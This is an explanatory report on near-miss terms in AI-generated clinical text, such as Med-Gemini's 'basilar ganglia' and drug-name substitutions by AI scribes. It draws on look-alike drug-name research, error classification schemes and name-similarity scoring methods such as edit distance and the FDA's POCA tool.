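# Near-miss clinical terms in AI output, and what look-alike drug names teach about catching them

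## Drug name confusion and AI-written clinical text: the background

Drug name confusion means mistaking one medicine for another because their names look or sound alike. For example, a doctor might pick the wrong drug from a menu, or a nurse might mishear a phone order, and the patient then takes a drug meant for a different illness. *Linguistic Analysis of Generic-Generic Drug Name Pairs Prone to Wrong-Drug Errors* (Karet, 2023) traces attempts to circulate lists of risky names back to the 1970s. Hospitals, regulators and naming committees have worked on the problem ever since.

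Software that writes clinical text can now make a similar mistake. A program drafting a doctor's note may write hydralazine, a blood pressure drug, for a patient who takes hydroxyzine, an antihistamine. It may also write "basilar ganglia", which is not a part of the brain. Both are near-miss terms, which are wrong clinical terms that seem plausible because they closely resemble the right ones.

### Brand names, generic names and the class affix

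Most medicines have a brand name for a company's product and a generic name for its active substance. For example, companies have sold the cholesterol drug simvastatin under the brand names Zocor and Lipex. Brand names can differ between countries, and one brand name may cover two different active ingredients, according to the American Medical Association's *United States Adopted Names naming guidelines*. Generic names are the same across countries, with rare exceptions, and nobody owns them.

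The World Health Organization (WHO) runs the programme that assigns generic drug names internationally, formally called international nonproprietary names (INN). The first list came out in 1953, and the total has since passed 8,000. The WHO's *Guidance on INN* sets out the procedure. A manufacturer applies, WHO staff check the suggested names for similarity to existing ones, a panel of experts agrees on one, and the WHO publishes it and allows four months for objections. In the United States, the United States Adopted Names (USAN) Council assigns generic names, and it needs the agreement of both the manufacturer and the WHO. A final name normally never changes, so a confusable pair from the 1950s can still be in use today.

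A modern generic name has a class affix, which shows what kind of drug it is, and a unique part, which distinguishes it from others in its class. For example, sildenafil (Viagra), vardenafil (Levitra) and tadalafil (Cialis) all end in -afil, the class affix for drugs that block the enzyme phosphodiesterase 5. The openings sil-, var- and tadal- are deliberately meaningless. A syllable in the middle sometimes narrows the class further, as -den- does in sildenafil and vardenafil, which have similar chemical structures. The class affix usually comes last, but cef-, which marks a family of antibiotics, comes first.

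Naming bodies call the class affix of a drug name the "stem", but some AI researchers use that word for the other part of the name. In *What's in a Name?*, a study of how language models handle drug names, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) call the class part the "affix" and the unique part the "stem". The stem of their made-up drug "dimicillin" is therefore dimi-, whereas a pharmacist would say it is -cillin.

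A doctor who meets a new name ending in -afil already knows roughly what the drug does, and without such endings everyone would have to learn thousands of names by rote. But shared endings also make names look and sound alike. Under the WHO's first naming principle, names should be distinctive in sound and spelling, and under its second, they should show how related drugs are related. Bryan, Aronson and colleagues (2015), in *Patient Safety in Medication Nomenclature*, examined 7,987 international names and found that these two aims conflict. Their clearest case is siplizumab, an antibody drug. Its ending, -lizumab, shows that it is an antibody, that it derives from a non-human antibody engineered to resemble a human one, and that it acts on the immune system. The ending takes up seven of the name's ten letters, and siplizumab differs from teplizumab only in the first two.

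Shared affixes explain only part of the confusion. Karet, who works for the USAN programme, analysed 95 pairs of generic names from two widely used American lists of drugs that people have mixed up. Only 31% of the pairs shared a class affix. Many of the others begin alike, such as chlorpromazine, an antipsychotic, and chlorpropamide, a diabetes drug, which share their first eight letters. Age may be part of the reason, since about 63% of the names on the two lists date from before 1980, and in the early decades namers often condensed a substance's chemical name, a practice they have since dropped. A few listed pairs, such as metformin and metronidazole, are not especially similar, which suggests that something besides the name contributed to the mix-ups.

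### Look-alike names and wrong-drug errors

Look-alike, sound-alike (LASA) names are drug names similar enough in spelling or sound for people to mistake one for the other. The confusion can involve two brand names, two generic names or one of each. The World Health Organization's *Medication safety for look-alike, sound-alike medicines* also applies the label to medicines with similar packaging, shape, colour or size. Those physical similarities matter on a pharmacy shelf, but only similar names are relevant to a typed note.

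A wrong-drug error is any event in which someone prescribes, dispenses, gives or records a drug other than the intended one, whatever the cause. Karet uses a narrower definition, in which the patient is prescribed one drug and receives another, and calls the result a LASA error when name similarity seems to be the cause. This leaves out cases where the prescription itself names the wrong drug and everyone follows it correctly, which are the main concern with AI-written notes.

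LASA errors make up a modest share of medication errors. Bryan and colleagues repeated an older American estimate of about one in four. A later review, *The problem of look-alike, sound-alike name errors* (2020), puts the share at 6.2% to 14.7% of medication error events, and at most 0.0022% of all prescriptions. Even that low rate can still mean many errors, because health systems issue a great many prescriptions.

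### Where a wrong name enters a drug order

*Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019), a primer on PSNet, the US government's patient safety website, divides a drug's path from doctor to patient into ordering, transcribing, dispensing and administration. A wrong drug name can enter at any of these steps.

At the ordering, or prescribing, stage, a clinician chooses the drug, dose and duration. Bryan and colleagues list a case in which a general practitioner prescribed mercaptopurine, which suppresses the bone marrow, to an infant who needed mercaptamine for cystinosis, a rare metabolic disease. After a month on the wrong drug, the infant's blood cell counts had collapsed, but the child later recovered fully.

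Transcribing means reading the order and copying it. In a paper system, a clerk, pharmacist or technician does this. According to PSNet, electronic records have reduced but not eliminated ordering and transcribing errors.

The World Health Organization's *Reporting and learning systems for medication errors* (2014) describes a dispensing error involving a 65-year-old woman with obstructive airways disease. Her doctor prescribed 40 mg a day of prednisolone, a steroid. The pharmacist instead picked up propranolol, a heart drug that can tighten the airways, and labelled it with instructions to take eight tablets a day. That would have been the correct dose with the intended 5 mg tablets, but the propranolol tablets were 40 mg each, making a total of 320 mg. She had trouble breathing soon after the first dose and died in hospital. The two drugs came from the same manufacturer in very similar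 packs, so the names alone do not explain the mistake.

Administration is the step when the patient gets the drug, usually from a nurse in hospital or by taking it themselves at home. In another of the cases that Bryan and colleagues collected, a nurse gave an elderly man hydromorphone instead of morphine, and he suffered a fatal respiratory arrest on his way home. MDedge's *Drug name confusion* describes a Tennessee nurse who was convicted in 2022 after a patient died. She had given the patient vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, instead of the sedative Versed.

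Fewer people are left to catch an error made late in the chain, but an error made at the start looks correct to everyone downstream. A pharmacist who receives a legible, properly spelled order for mercaptopurine can tell that the name is wrong only from other information, such as the patient's age, the dose or the indication (the condition for which the drug is given). Errors of all kinds are also most common at the start of the chain. The World Health Organization's *Medication without harm* (2023) puts 53% of preventable medication errors at prescribing and 36% at monitoring, a stage it adds after administration. Those figures include wrong doses and drug interactions as well as wrong names.

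### Who works on the problem

Before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a new drug, its reviewers compare the proposed brand name with existing ones in spelling, pronunciation and several samples of handwriting. After approval, the agency collects reports of suspected medication errors, and according to Karet it receives more than 100,000 a year. Reporting is voluntary for health workers and patients. The FDA can act on these reports by changing a drug's name. FDA's *Medication Errors Related to CDER-Regulated Drug Products*, a page from the agency's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER), lists the antidepressant Brintellix, which got a new brand name because people confused it with the antiplatelet drug Brilinta.

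The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) is an American non-profit organisation with no regulatory powers. It gathers error reports from health care workers, investigates them and publishes what it learns. Its best-known product is the *List of Confused Drug Names* (2024), which hospitals use to decide which drugs need extra safeguards, such as Tall Man lettering, which prints the differing letters of similar names in capitals. MDedge reported that the list had about 528 entries in 2023, but each pair appears twice, once under each name, so there are about half as many distinct pairs. The entries are based on individual reports, so they show that people have confused two names but not how often.

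These bodies do two kinds of work that outsiders tend to confuse. Medication safety means preventing errors in how people prescribe, dispense and take medicines. Pharmacovigilance means collecting and analysing reports of harm from medicines, even when everyone used them correctly. A severe reaction to a sulfa drug in a patient with no history of allergy belongs to pharmacovigilance, because nobody has made an error. If a pharmacist notices at the counter that a prescription for mercaptopurine should have been for mercaptamine, the case belongs to medication safety, even though no harm has occurred.

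In practice the fields overlap. The definition of pharmacovigilance in the World Health Organization's *Regulation and Prequalification* covers prevention and any other medicine-related problem, and in 2014 the WHO issued guidance to encourage national pharmacovigilance centres to analyse errors as well as side effects. The distinction still matters when looking for evidence, because a database of harm, such as the WHO's VigiBase, is a poor place to find wrong names that someone caught in time.

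### From a recorded consultation to the patient's record

An AI scribe is software that turns a recorded consultation into a draft clinical note. A phone or a microphone in the room records the conversation, and a speech recogniser converts the audio into a transcript. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, condenses the transcript into a note under the usual headings of history, current medicines, examination and plan. The clinician reads, corrects and signs the draft, which then enters the patient's record. Some products merge the transcribing and drafting steps.

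Suppose a patient says she takes hydroxyzine for itching, but the note lists hydralazine. The speech recogniser may have output the wrong word, so that the language model received a transcript in which the mention of itching was the only clue to the error. Or the transcript may have been right and the model wrote the wrong name in the draft. Comparing the draft with the transcript would expose the model's error but not the recogniser's, because the two would agree, and someone would have to check the recording. Whether the recording still exists depends on the product and the hospital's rules. An error can also begin, as it could before this software existed, with the patient or doctor saying the wrong name, which the software then reproduces accurately.

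The clinician who signs a draft note is usually its only reviewer, and often the only person besides the patient who heard the conversation. A drug order, by contrast, passes through several hands, and the pharmacist and the nurse each bring some information of their own. Later readers have only the note. A colleague who sees the patient six months later may renew a prescription from the list of current medicines. If that list wrongly includes hydralazine, the pharmacy receives a clear, correctly spelled order for it. Under PSNet's definition, a medication error can only occur between the decision to prescribe and the moment the patient gets the drug. A wrong name that sits unused in a patient's history is not yet a medication error, so a count of medication errors would leave it out.

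Writers on AI use two general words for false output. A hallucination is fluent text from a model that neither its input nor the facts support. Confabulation is a term from neurology for filling a gap in memory with invented material, without intending to deceive. Some writers prefer it for language models because a model has no senses to be deceived. Both words describe how an error came about. Most people would call it a hallucination if the language model itself swapped hydroxyzine for hydralazine, but a transcription error if the speech recogniser did. The clinician reviewing the draft sees the same correctly spelled drug name in both cases.

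## Blends, substitutions and invented names: a distinct class of error?

The best-known near-miss term from an AI system is "basilar ganglia". It appeared in *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024), a preprint that introduced several models in Med-Gemini, Google's family of medical AI models. Google trained one of them, Med-Gemini-3D, to write radiology reports from CT scans, using 657,719 scans and their reports from American hospitals. The preprint shows the model's report on one head scan beside the radiologist's. The model listed an "old left basilar ganglia infarct", a finding that the radiologist had missed.

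An infarct is an area of tissue that has died for lack of blood. The basal ganglia are clusters of grey matter deep in the brain that help with movement, learning and emotion. The basilar artery carries blood to the brainstem. The model's term combines words from "basal ganglia" and "basilar artery".

### Who noticed, and what Google changed

Bryan Moore, a neurologist who also researches AI, spotted the term. According to The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), he told Google about it on LinkedIn and contacted the preprint's authors. Google employees replied that it was a typo. The company then changed "basilar" to "basal" in the blog post announcing the models, without acknowledging the edit. After Moore criticised this publicly, Google restored the model's original wording and added an explanatory caption. The preprint still contained the error when The Verge published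 its story.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1164* dates the preprint to 6 May 2024 and the story to 4 August 2025. The fifteen months between them are probably the time the error took to reach the press, because The Verge reported that Moore saw the preprint early on. Tangermann wrote instead, in *Doctors Horrified After Google’s Healthcare AI Makes Up a Body Part*, that it took over a year for anyone to catch the error. Neither article gives the date of Moore's first message. Google's own checks failed, even though the preprint had more than 50 authors and medical professionals reviewed it before publication.

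### A misspelling or a hallucination?

Google's fullest explanation is the caption in Corrado and Barral's blog post *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* (2024), which describes "basilar" as "a common mis-transcription of 'basal'" that the model learned from its training data, and adds that the meaning of the report is unchanged. This is more specific than "typo". Radiologists usually dictate their reports, so a typist or a speech recogniser could have turned "basal" into "basilar" in many of the training reports. The slip is easy to make because doctors use the two adjectives interchangeably in some phrases, such as basal or basilar skull fracture.

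The experts The Verge interviewed were more worried. Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, thought the error was much more likely to be a hallucination than a typo. Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer at the hospital group Providence, called the error "super dangerous" and said he did not trust human reviewers to catch such mistakes. Jonathan Chen, a professor of medicine at Stanford, left open whether it was a typo or a meaningful difference.

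Part of this dispute is about where the term came from. The caption gives no count or example, but Google could largely settle that question by searching its training reports for "basilar ganglia" and publishing the count. If the phrase appears regularly, the model probably copied it. If it rarely appears, the model probably put the phrase together itself, although it could also have learned it from the general text used to train the original Gemini models. Another test would be to run the model on many scans showing damage to the basal ganglia and check whether "basilar" appears about as often in its output as in the training reports.

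A radiologist could separately check whether the meaning changed by looking at where on the scan the dead tissue lies. The wording already favours Google's view, since both "left" and "ganglia" point to the basal ganglia. The online reference Radiopaedia describes these as paired nuclei, whereas the basilar artery is a single vessel in the midline. Google is probably right that a careful reader would have understood the report, and its account of the error's origin is plausible but unproven. The output is still wrong, however. A model that has learned a common mistake will repeat it, and the result is still a hallucination by the usual definition, because neither the scan nor anatomy supports the term.

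### Three kinds of near-miss term

A blend is a near-miss term that combines parts of real terms but names nothing, such as "basilar ganglia". A substitution is a real, correctly spelled term used in place of another, such as cetirizine (an antihistamine) for Cetraben (a skin moisturiser). An invented name follows drug-naming rules but belongs to no drug, such as Mo and colleagues' "dimicillin".

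Blends, substitutions and invented names differ in which simple checks they pass. A spelling check looks at each word on its own. A terminology lookup searches for the whole term in a maintained list of accepted clinical terms and codes, such as RxNorm for drugs or SNOMED CT for clinical terms generally. A source check compares the term with the conversation, scan or document that the text is supposed to reflect.

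"Basilar" and "ganglia" are both real words, so a spelling checker with a medical dictionary accepts them, though it would usually reject a blend inside a single word. Only a lookup of the whole phrase finds the problem. A lookup also depends on which terms the list's editors have accepted, and they go by usage as much as logic. According to Radiopaedia, "basal ganglia" is a misnomer, because a ganglion properly lies outside the central nervous system, and the official anatomical name translates as "basal nuclei". Terminologies include "basal ganglia" anyway because nearly everyone uses it. If "basilar ganglia" is as common a mistake as Google says, a list compiled automatically from real reports might include that too.

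A substitution passes both the spelling check and the lookup. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a test of an AI scribe that uses video as well as sound, the scribe recorded a combination of dutasteride and tamsulosin as solifenacin and tamsulosin. Both combinations exist, and doctors prescribe both for urinary symptoms in men, but dutasteride shrinks the prostate while solifenacin relaxes the bladder. A reader with only the note would see nothing wrong. To discover the error, someone would have to check the recording or the medicine box, or know why the patient was taking the drug.

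An invented name fails a lookup, but it can look right to an expert. A pharmacist who sees "dimicillin" will recognise -cillin as the class affix for penicillins and may assume it is one they have not met before. New drugs come out every year, so an unfamiliar name is weak evidence of an error. A spelling checker may underline the name, but ordinary checkers also underline many real drug names, and people learn to ignore the underlines.

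Blends and invented names both fail a lookup, but the intended term is easier to recover from a blend. A reader who notices "basilar ganglia" can usually work out what the writer meant. "Dimicillin" shows only that the drug is a penicillin, so the reader has to go back to the source to find out which one the patient takes.

### Where existing error schemes put these terms

Researchers who evaluate AI-written notes usually sort errors by what happened to the information. Hose, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI*, divided errors first by whether they arose at the input or the output stage, and then into specific types. They work at MedStar Health, an American hospital group. An overlapping team there, Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, set out four types of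 error for AI scribes:

- An omission leaves out key information, such as which ear the doctor examined.
- An addition puts in something inappropriate or irrelevant, such as a medicine for flare-ups when the patient had not mentioned any recent ones.
- A wrong output is an incorrect statement, such as one that links contrast dye to the wrong test.
- Irrelevant or misplaced text is technically correct but does not suit the clinical context, such as dwelling on steroid injections that have no bearing on the visit.

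To test the scheme, Biro and colleagues turned 11 real outpatient visits into scripts, which medical residents and researchers read aloud as doctor and patient. Two commercial AI scribes produced 44 draft notes from these readings. The notes contained 127 errors, of which 88 were omissions and only 10 were wrong outputs.

Most near-miss terms would count as wrong outputs, but that category also covers mistakes unrelated to similar words, so the ten cases could include several confused names or none. Reviewers could also classify the same substitution differently. If a note lists hydralazine instead of hydroxyzine, one reviewer might record a single wrong output, and another the omission of hydroxyzine and the addition of hydralazine.

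Other schemes split these errors differently. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports on a pilot in which physicians checked 356 AI-written notes for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias. A wrong drug name could count there as a hallucination, even if the speech recogniser had transcribed it wrongly and the language model had only copied it. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, a plan for a study of AI-written discharge documents, has seven categories, in which an incorrect therapy is a factual error and one that does not appear in the source documents is a hallucination. Cetirizine in place of Cetraben would fit both descriptions.

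Radiology researchers come closest to giving near-miss terms a separate category, perhaps because their field has long relied on dictation. *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025) separates transcription errors from errors of negation, left and right, and change over time. Its transcription category covers typing errors, misspellings and incorrect medical terminology, so "basilar ganglia" would belong there. *ReXErr* (2024), a method for planting realistic mistakes in radiology reports, includes swaps between words that sound alike, such as "so as" for "psoas", a muscle of the lower back. Both categories mix near-miss terms with ordinary typing slips, and both describe mistakes people make when they dictate or type, although a language model can produce the same wrong words without any dictation.

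### The case for a separate class

Similar names make some errors predictable. People can list pairs of names that an AI scribe might confuse, as ISMP has done for human errors, but nobody can list in advance every fact that a scribe might leave out. Developers could use a list of pairs, which a count of wrong outputs doesn't provide, to test a scribe before any hospital uses it.

The useful checks also differ. A terminology lookup can find a blend or an invented name without access to the conversation, but it cannot find an omission or a left-sided pain recorded as right-sided.

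Near-miss terms also weaken Biro and colleagues' suggestion that clinicians may find additions and wrong outputs easier to catch than omissions. Their reasoning is that a reader only has to recognise an error on the page, but has to remember what is missing to notice an omission. That is reasonable for a statement that seems odd, but less convincing for hydralazine in a list of medicines, where the wrong word looks much like the right one and is just as ordinary.

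### The case against

The harm from a near-miss term depends on what the error changes. *ReEvalMed* (2025), a proposal for judging AI-written radiology reports by their clinical effect, treats typing and grammatical errors as usually harmless but misleading when they change a sentence's meaning. By that standard, the Med-Gemini blend was probably minor. Confusing the two structures would matter most in an emergency. The neurology reference MedLink recommends clot-dissolving drugs for an acute stroke in the basilar artery's territory and describes mechanically removing the clot as beneficial. But Med-Gemini had reported an old infarct, for which neither treatment would be appropriate. Writing mercaptopurine for mercaptamine, by contrast, can severely lower a child's blood cell counts, yet a single total for near-miss terms would give the two errors equal weight.

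Google took the opposite approach in its own evaluation. Radiologists compared AI reports with the originals, without knowing which was which, and graded them with a rubric based on the effect on patient care. A rater could therefore accept a report that contained "basilar ganglia" if the patient's treatment would stay the same. That is a sensible way to judge a single report, but it may hide a fault that matters in the next one. If another program shortened "basilar ganglia infarct" to "basilar infarct" in a summary, a harmless blend would become a substitution that suggests damage in a different part of the brain.

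Some errors are also hard to classify. Dutasteride and solifenacin look nothing alike, and the two combination products resemble each other only because both contain tamsulosin. Shah described another such case to The Verge, in which a doctor writes "ASA 325 mg", meaning aspirin, and the software interprets ASA as an anaesthesia assessment. The shared abbreviation causes the error, but the result is not a near-miss term because the expanded terms are not similar.

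A more serious objection is that no single check works for all three kinds. A lookup catches blends and invented names but misses every substitution. Catching a substitution requires comparing the note with its source, as does catching any other false statement, such as a wrong dose or side. For someone choosing safeguards, a substitution may therefore have more in common with a wrong dose than with a nonexistent term such as "basilar ganglia".

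These objections count against using near-miss terms as a replacement for the existing categories, but not against recording them as well. A reviewer could mark hydralazine as a wrong output, rate its severity and add that it is a substitution for a similar name. Hose and colleagues already rate clinical significance separately from error type. In their test of an AI scribe they judged 55% of the errors to be of low significance and 45% moderate. An extra label would let a hospital count confused names without treating them all as equally dangerous. It should specify the kind, because that determines which check has a chance of working:

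| Kind | Example | What a reader sees | Simple check that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | "Basilar ganglia" for basal ganglia | Familiar words in a combination that sounds right | Look up the whole phrase in a terminology |
| Substitution | Cetirizine for Cetraben | A real medicine, correctly spelled | Compare the name with the recording or source document; the indication may also expose it |
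| Invented name | "Dimicillin" | What seems to be an unfamiliar penicillin | Look up the name in an up-to-date drug list |

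## How people confuse drug names, and how similarity is scored

People misread drug names, mishear them, or forget them in the seconds between reading an order and acting on it. In each case, they tend to replace a rare name with a familiar one. Psychologists have measured these tendencies, and regulators use software that scores how alike two names are so they can reject a risky name before the drug goes on sale.

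### Misreading, mishearing and forgetting

Skilled readers recognise a word from some of its letters, its length and its context, and guess the rest from what they expect to see. They guess more when the handwriting is bad, the label is small or they are in a hurry. *Effects of frequency and similarity neighborhoods on pharmacists’ visual perception* (2003) describes two experiments on three properties that might make a drug name easier to misread: how often doctors prescribe the drug, how many other names closely resemble its name (psychologists call these "neighbours"), and how often doctors prescribe the drugs with those similar names. If all three matter, the name most likely to be misread is that of a rarely prescribed drug with many neighbours among commonly prescribed drugs.

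*Listen carefully*, a study of spoken drug names, examined the same properties in clinicians and lay people. Background noise and unfamiliarity both had large effects on how well listeners identified a name. Similar names reduced accuracy only among clinicians, especially when doctors often prescribed the similar drugs. This is likely because lay people do not know the similar names, so they cannot mistake what they hear for one of them. When a listener substituted one name for another, the wrong name almost always belonged to a more frequently prescribed drug.

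Memory can fail even when a person has read or heard the name correctly. A nurse who reads an order at a desk and walks to the medicine cabinet has to remember the name on the way. *Drug Name Recall* studied this with a standard laboratory task in which people see a list of names and then recall as many as they can. Clinicians usually have to remember only one name, but the study assumes that both tasks involve the same memory process. *Drug Name Recall* tested whether prescribing frequency, familiarity and two measures of similarity predicted errors.

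Favoring a familiar name can be rational. Suppose a smudged word fits two names equally well, and doctors prescribe one of the drugs 100 times as often as the other. A pharmacist who always guesses the common drug will be right about 99% of the time, but every patient who needed the rare one will get the wrong drug.

Slips in choosing from a menu can go the other way, replacing a common drug with a rare one. *TOP-MEDS CERT* (Lambert, Abrams and colleagues, 2017), the final report of a US research programme on medication safety, describes a Chicago hospital where doctors confused cyclosporine, which suppresses the immune system, with cycloserine, an antibiotic for tuberculosis. The two names were next to each other on the ordering screen. Of the 16 orders for cycloserine over more than six years, 11 were apparently meant for cyclosporine. Doctors ordered cyclosporine roughly 1,100 times as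 often as cycloserine, so a slip in fewer than one per thousand cyclosporine orders was enough to outnumber the five genuine orders for cycloserine.

### Edit distance

The simplest way to score similarity is by edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one name into the other. Bryan and colleagues give the example of mercaptopurine and mercaptamine. Turning the first into the second takes four edits: replacing the "o" with "a" and the "p" after it with "m", then deleting the "u" and "r" that follow.

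A computer finds the minimum by filling in a grid. The cell in row *i* and column *j* holds the fewest edits that turn the first *i* letters of one name into the first *j* letters of the other. Each cell takes the smallest of three numbers:

- the cell above plus 1, for a deletion
- the cell to the left plus 1, for an insertion
- the diagonal cell, plus 1 if the two letters differ and plus nothing if they match

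The last cell holds the distance between the full names.

Three edits change a short name more than a long one, so researchers often convert the distance into a similarity between 0 and 1:

similarity = 1 − (edits ÷ letters in the longer name)

Penicillin is an antibiotic, and penicillamine removes excess copper from the body in Wilson's disease. A clinician who picks penicillamine by mistake when recording a penicillin allergy may leave the patient without an allergy warning. Changing "penicillin" to "penicillamine" takes 3 edits, which are inserting "a" and "m" after "penicill" and adding "e" at the end. The longer name has 13 letters, so the similarity is 1 − 3/13, or 0.77.

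Bryan and colleagues used the unconverted edit distance to look for close pairs among international generic names. Comparing all 7,111 single-word names with one another would have taken more than 50 million calculations, so they compared a random sample of 71 with the full list. Pairs that shared a class affix were often fewer than five edits apart.

### Shared letter pairs

Another method splits each name into overlapping pairs of letters and counts the pairs that both names contain. Penicillin has nine: pe, en, ni, ic, ci, il, ll, li and in. Penicillamine has twelve: pe, en, ni, ic, ci, il, ll, la, am, mi, in and ne. They share eight, all of penicillin's except li. The Dice coefficient doubles the number of shared pairs and divides it by the total in both names:

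similarity = (2 × shared pairs) ÷ (pairs in the first name + pairs in the second)

For penicillin and penicillamine this gives 16/21, or 0.76, almost the same as the score from edit distance.

Both methods also work on phrases. Turning "basal ganglia" into "basilar ganglia" takes 3 edits, replacing the second "a" of "basal" with "i" and adding "a" and "r" after the "l". The longer phrase has 15 characters including the space, so the similarity is 0.80. If the space counts as a character, the phrases have 12 and 14 letter pairs and share 9, which gives 18/26, or 0.69. Most of that similarity comes from the shared word "ganglia". "Basal" and "basilar" alone score only 0.57 by edits and 0.40 by letter pairs.

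| Names | Edits | Similarity by edits | Similarity by letter pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycloserine, cyclosporine | 2 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Basal ganglia, basilar ganglia | 3 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Penicillin, penicillamine | 3 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Hydroxyzine, hydralazine | 3 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Morphine, hydromorphone | 6 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Cetirizine, Cetraben | 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Neither method gives extra weight to the start of a name. Edit distance counts a changed first letter the same as any other changed letter, and the Dice coefficient gives the first letter less weight than middle letters because it belongs to only one letter pair instead of two. This matches human error poorly, because names that begin alike appear close together in alphabetical menus and on pharmacy shelves. BI-SIM, a more elaborate letter-pair measure, does give extra weight to the beginnings of names. Lambert and colleagues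 describe it as the most accurate measure for predicting drug name confusion. Its score for cycloserine and cyclosporine is 0.83.

### Comparing sounds

Spelling scores count every substitution equally. Paxil, an antidepressant, and Taxol, a cancer drug, differ in two of their five letters, so their similarity by edits is 0.60. It would still be 0.60 if Taxol began with "z". But "p" and "t" sound similar, because both are short bursts of air made without the voice and differ only in where the mouth blocks the air.

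Phonetic alignment takes this into account. The program first converts each name from letters to speech sounds. It then scores each pair of sounds, one from each name, by how similarly a speaker produces them, for example whether the lips or the tongue block the air and whether the vocal cords vibrate. Finally, it lines up the two sequences to get the highest total score, leaving gaps where one name has extra sounds. The result depends on the pronunciation the program assumes, and people often disagree about how to say a drug name.

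### The FDA's POCA software

The FDA combines both approaches in Phonetic and Orthographic Computer Analysis (POCA), a program anyone can use online. POCA gives each pair of names a phonetic score for sound and an orthographic score for spelling, both from 0 to 100, and averages them into a combined score. The FDA's *Best Practices in Developing Proprietary Names for Human Prescription Drug Products* (2020), a guidance for companies choosing brand names, says the phonetic score comes from an alignment method called ALINE.

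The spelling score combines several measures, including letters in the same position, the longest unbroken run of shared letters, and the longest set of letters that appear in the same order in both names. The FDA revised it in December 2016 because electronic prescribing had changed the kinds of error in its reports. The revision gives more weight to the beginning of the name, especially the first three letters, and to exact matches.

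A reviewer enters a proposed name, and POCA returns existing names with a combined score of at least 55. The guidance then sorts pairs into three bands:

| Combined score | Band | How the FDA reviews the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 70 or more | Highly similar | The pair is a concern, and different strengths or doses often cannot prevent a mix-up |
| 55 to 69 | Moderately similar | Reviewers check whether the names start with the same letter and share a run of at least three letters, and whether the drugs come in similar strengths or doses |
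| 54 or less | Low similarity | The pair is generally acceptable unless other evidence points to confusion |

Strength and dose matter in the middle band because they usually appear beside the name on a prescription. A pharmacist who misreads the name may catch the mistake from the strength if one drug comes only as 5 mg tablets and the other only as 200 mg tablets, but not if both come in 10 mg tablets.

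The combined score can hide a strong similarity in spelling or sound alone. For example, two names that score 76 for spelling and 36 for sound average only 56. The FDA therefore notes that a score of 70 or more on either component raises similar concerns.

The exact limits are partly a matter of convention. An earlier draft of the guidance started the middle band at 50, according to RAPS's *What's in a Drug Name*, a news report from a professional society for regulatory specialists. Karet says that the USAN Council's staff consider whether there is a conflict when a score is 70 or more, and that 80 or more usually rules a name out. *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors during Computerized Entry*, a hospital study, used other measures and required at least 0.40 on both BI-SIM and a sound-based measure called Editex. The researchers chose that figure "somewhat arbitrarily"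 after looking at the scores of many pairs already known to be confusing.

The FDA also runs simulation studies, in which health professionals on its staff respond to the proposed name. These studies are small, so an error in one is a strong warning, but the FDA cautions that the absence of errors does not show that a name is safe. If a name causes one error per 1,000 readings, a study with 100 readings has only about a 10% chance of producing one. When an error occurs, reviewers can move a low-scoring pair into the middle band and examine it more closely.

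### How confused names score

If similarity causes mix-ups, names that people have confused should score high. Karet checked this by running POCA on her 95 listed pairs, for which the FDA or ISMP recommends Tall Man lettering. The mean combined score was 69.5, just below the high-similarity threshold of 70, which 48% of the pairs reached. The pairs were closer in spelling (mean 75.1) than in sound (mean 63.9). The most similar were hydroxyprogesterone and medroxyprogesterone, at 90, and the least similar were metformin and metronidazole, at 46.

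Six of the 95 pairs scored below 55, so a search at the FDA's usual limit would not have returned them. Five of the six scored at least 50 and would have fallen in the middle band of the earlier draft, although the FDA has also changed the spelling score since then. One of the five pairs is olanzapine and quetiapine, antipsychotics whose names have similar endings but which also have similar uses.

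The scores for morphine and hydromorphone are harder to interpret. Their combined score is only 56, the average of 76 for spelling and 36 for sound. Karet concludes that if the names do contribute to these mix-ups, making them look different in writing may help more than making them sound different. The simpler spelling measures in the table above score the pair at about 0.5, so whether the names count as look-alikes depends on the method. POCA probably scores them higher because it gives weight to long runs of shared letters, such as "morph".

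A high score is also a weak predictor of which names people will confuse. For 72% of the names in Karet's study, POCA found at least one marketed drug with a closer name than the one paired with it on the list. Each name scored 70 or more against an average of 11.2 others, with 52 for dopamine, 33 for penicillin and 30 for penicillamine. Safety bodies have not flagged most of these pairs, perhaps because the drugs are rare, come in different forms or seldom appear in the same ward or pharmacy.

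Karet had no comparison group of pairs that people had not confused, so her figures cannot show how well POCA separates risky pairs from safe ones, though they suggest a large overlap. More than a third of the listed pairs scored 65 or less. USAN staff find conflicts in that range for almost every proposed name and do not reject names because of them. For the link between similarity and error, the FDA relies on other evidence, chiefly *Similarity as a risk factor in drug-name confusion errors* (1999). That case-control study tested how accurately several similarity measures predicted confusion. According to the FDA's summary of the research, names involved in errors were more alike than names that were not. That difference is a good reason to screen names, but it does not mean the score can reliably predict whether a particular pair will be confused.

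### Laboratory tests and real pharmacy errors

Another approach is to test people directly. People rarely make errors under normal conditions, so researchers make the task harder until there are enough mistakes to compare error rates between names. The test is useful only if the names people confuse in the laboratory are also the ones they confuse in pharmacies.

Lambert and colleagues report an early test of this with pairs such as hydroxyzine and hydralazine. Eighty doctors, nurses, pharmacists, technicians and lay people took tests of vision, hearing and short-term memory. The best statistical model based on their results explained 37% of the variation in error rates across pairs at one large pharmacy chain. At a second chain, the laboratory results explained 45%.

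But regulators have to judge a single proposed name, which people might confuse with several others. Hydroxyzine, for instance, can be mistaken for hydralazine, Hydrocet, Thorazine and hydrochlorothiazide. In *Psycholinguistic tests predict real-world drug name confusion error rates*, Lambert, Schroeder and colleagues (2025) therefore tested 77 individual names and compared each one's laboratory error rate with its total error rate in practice.

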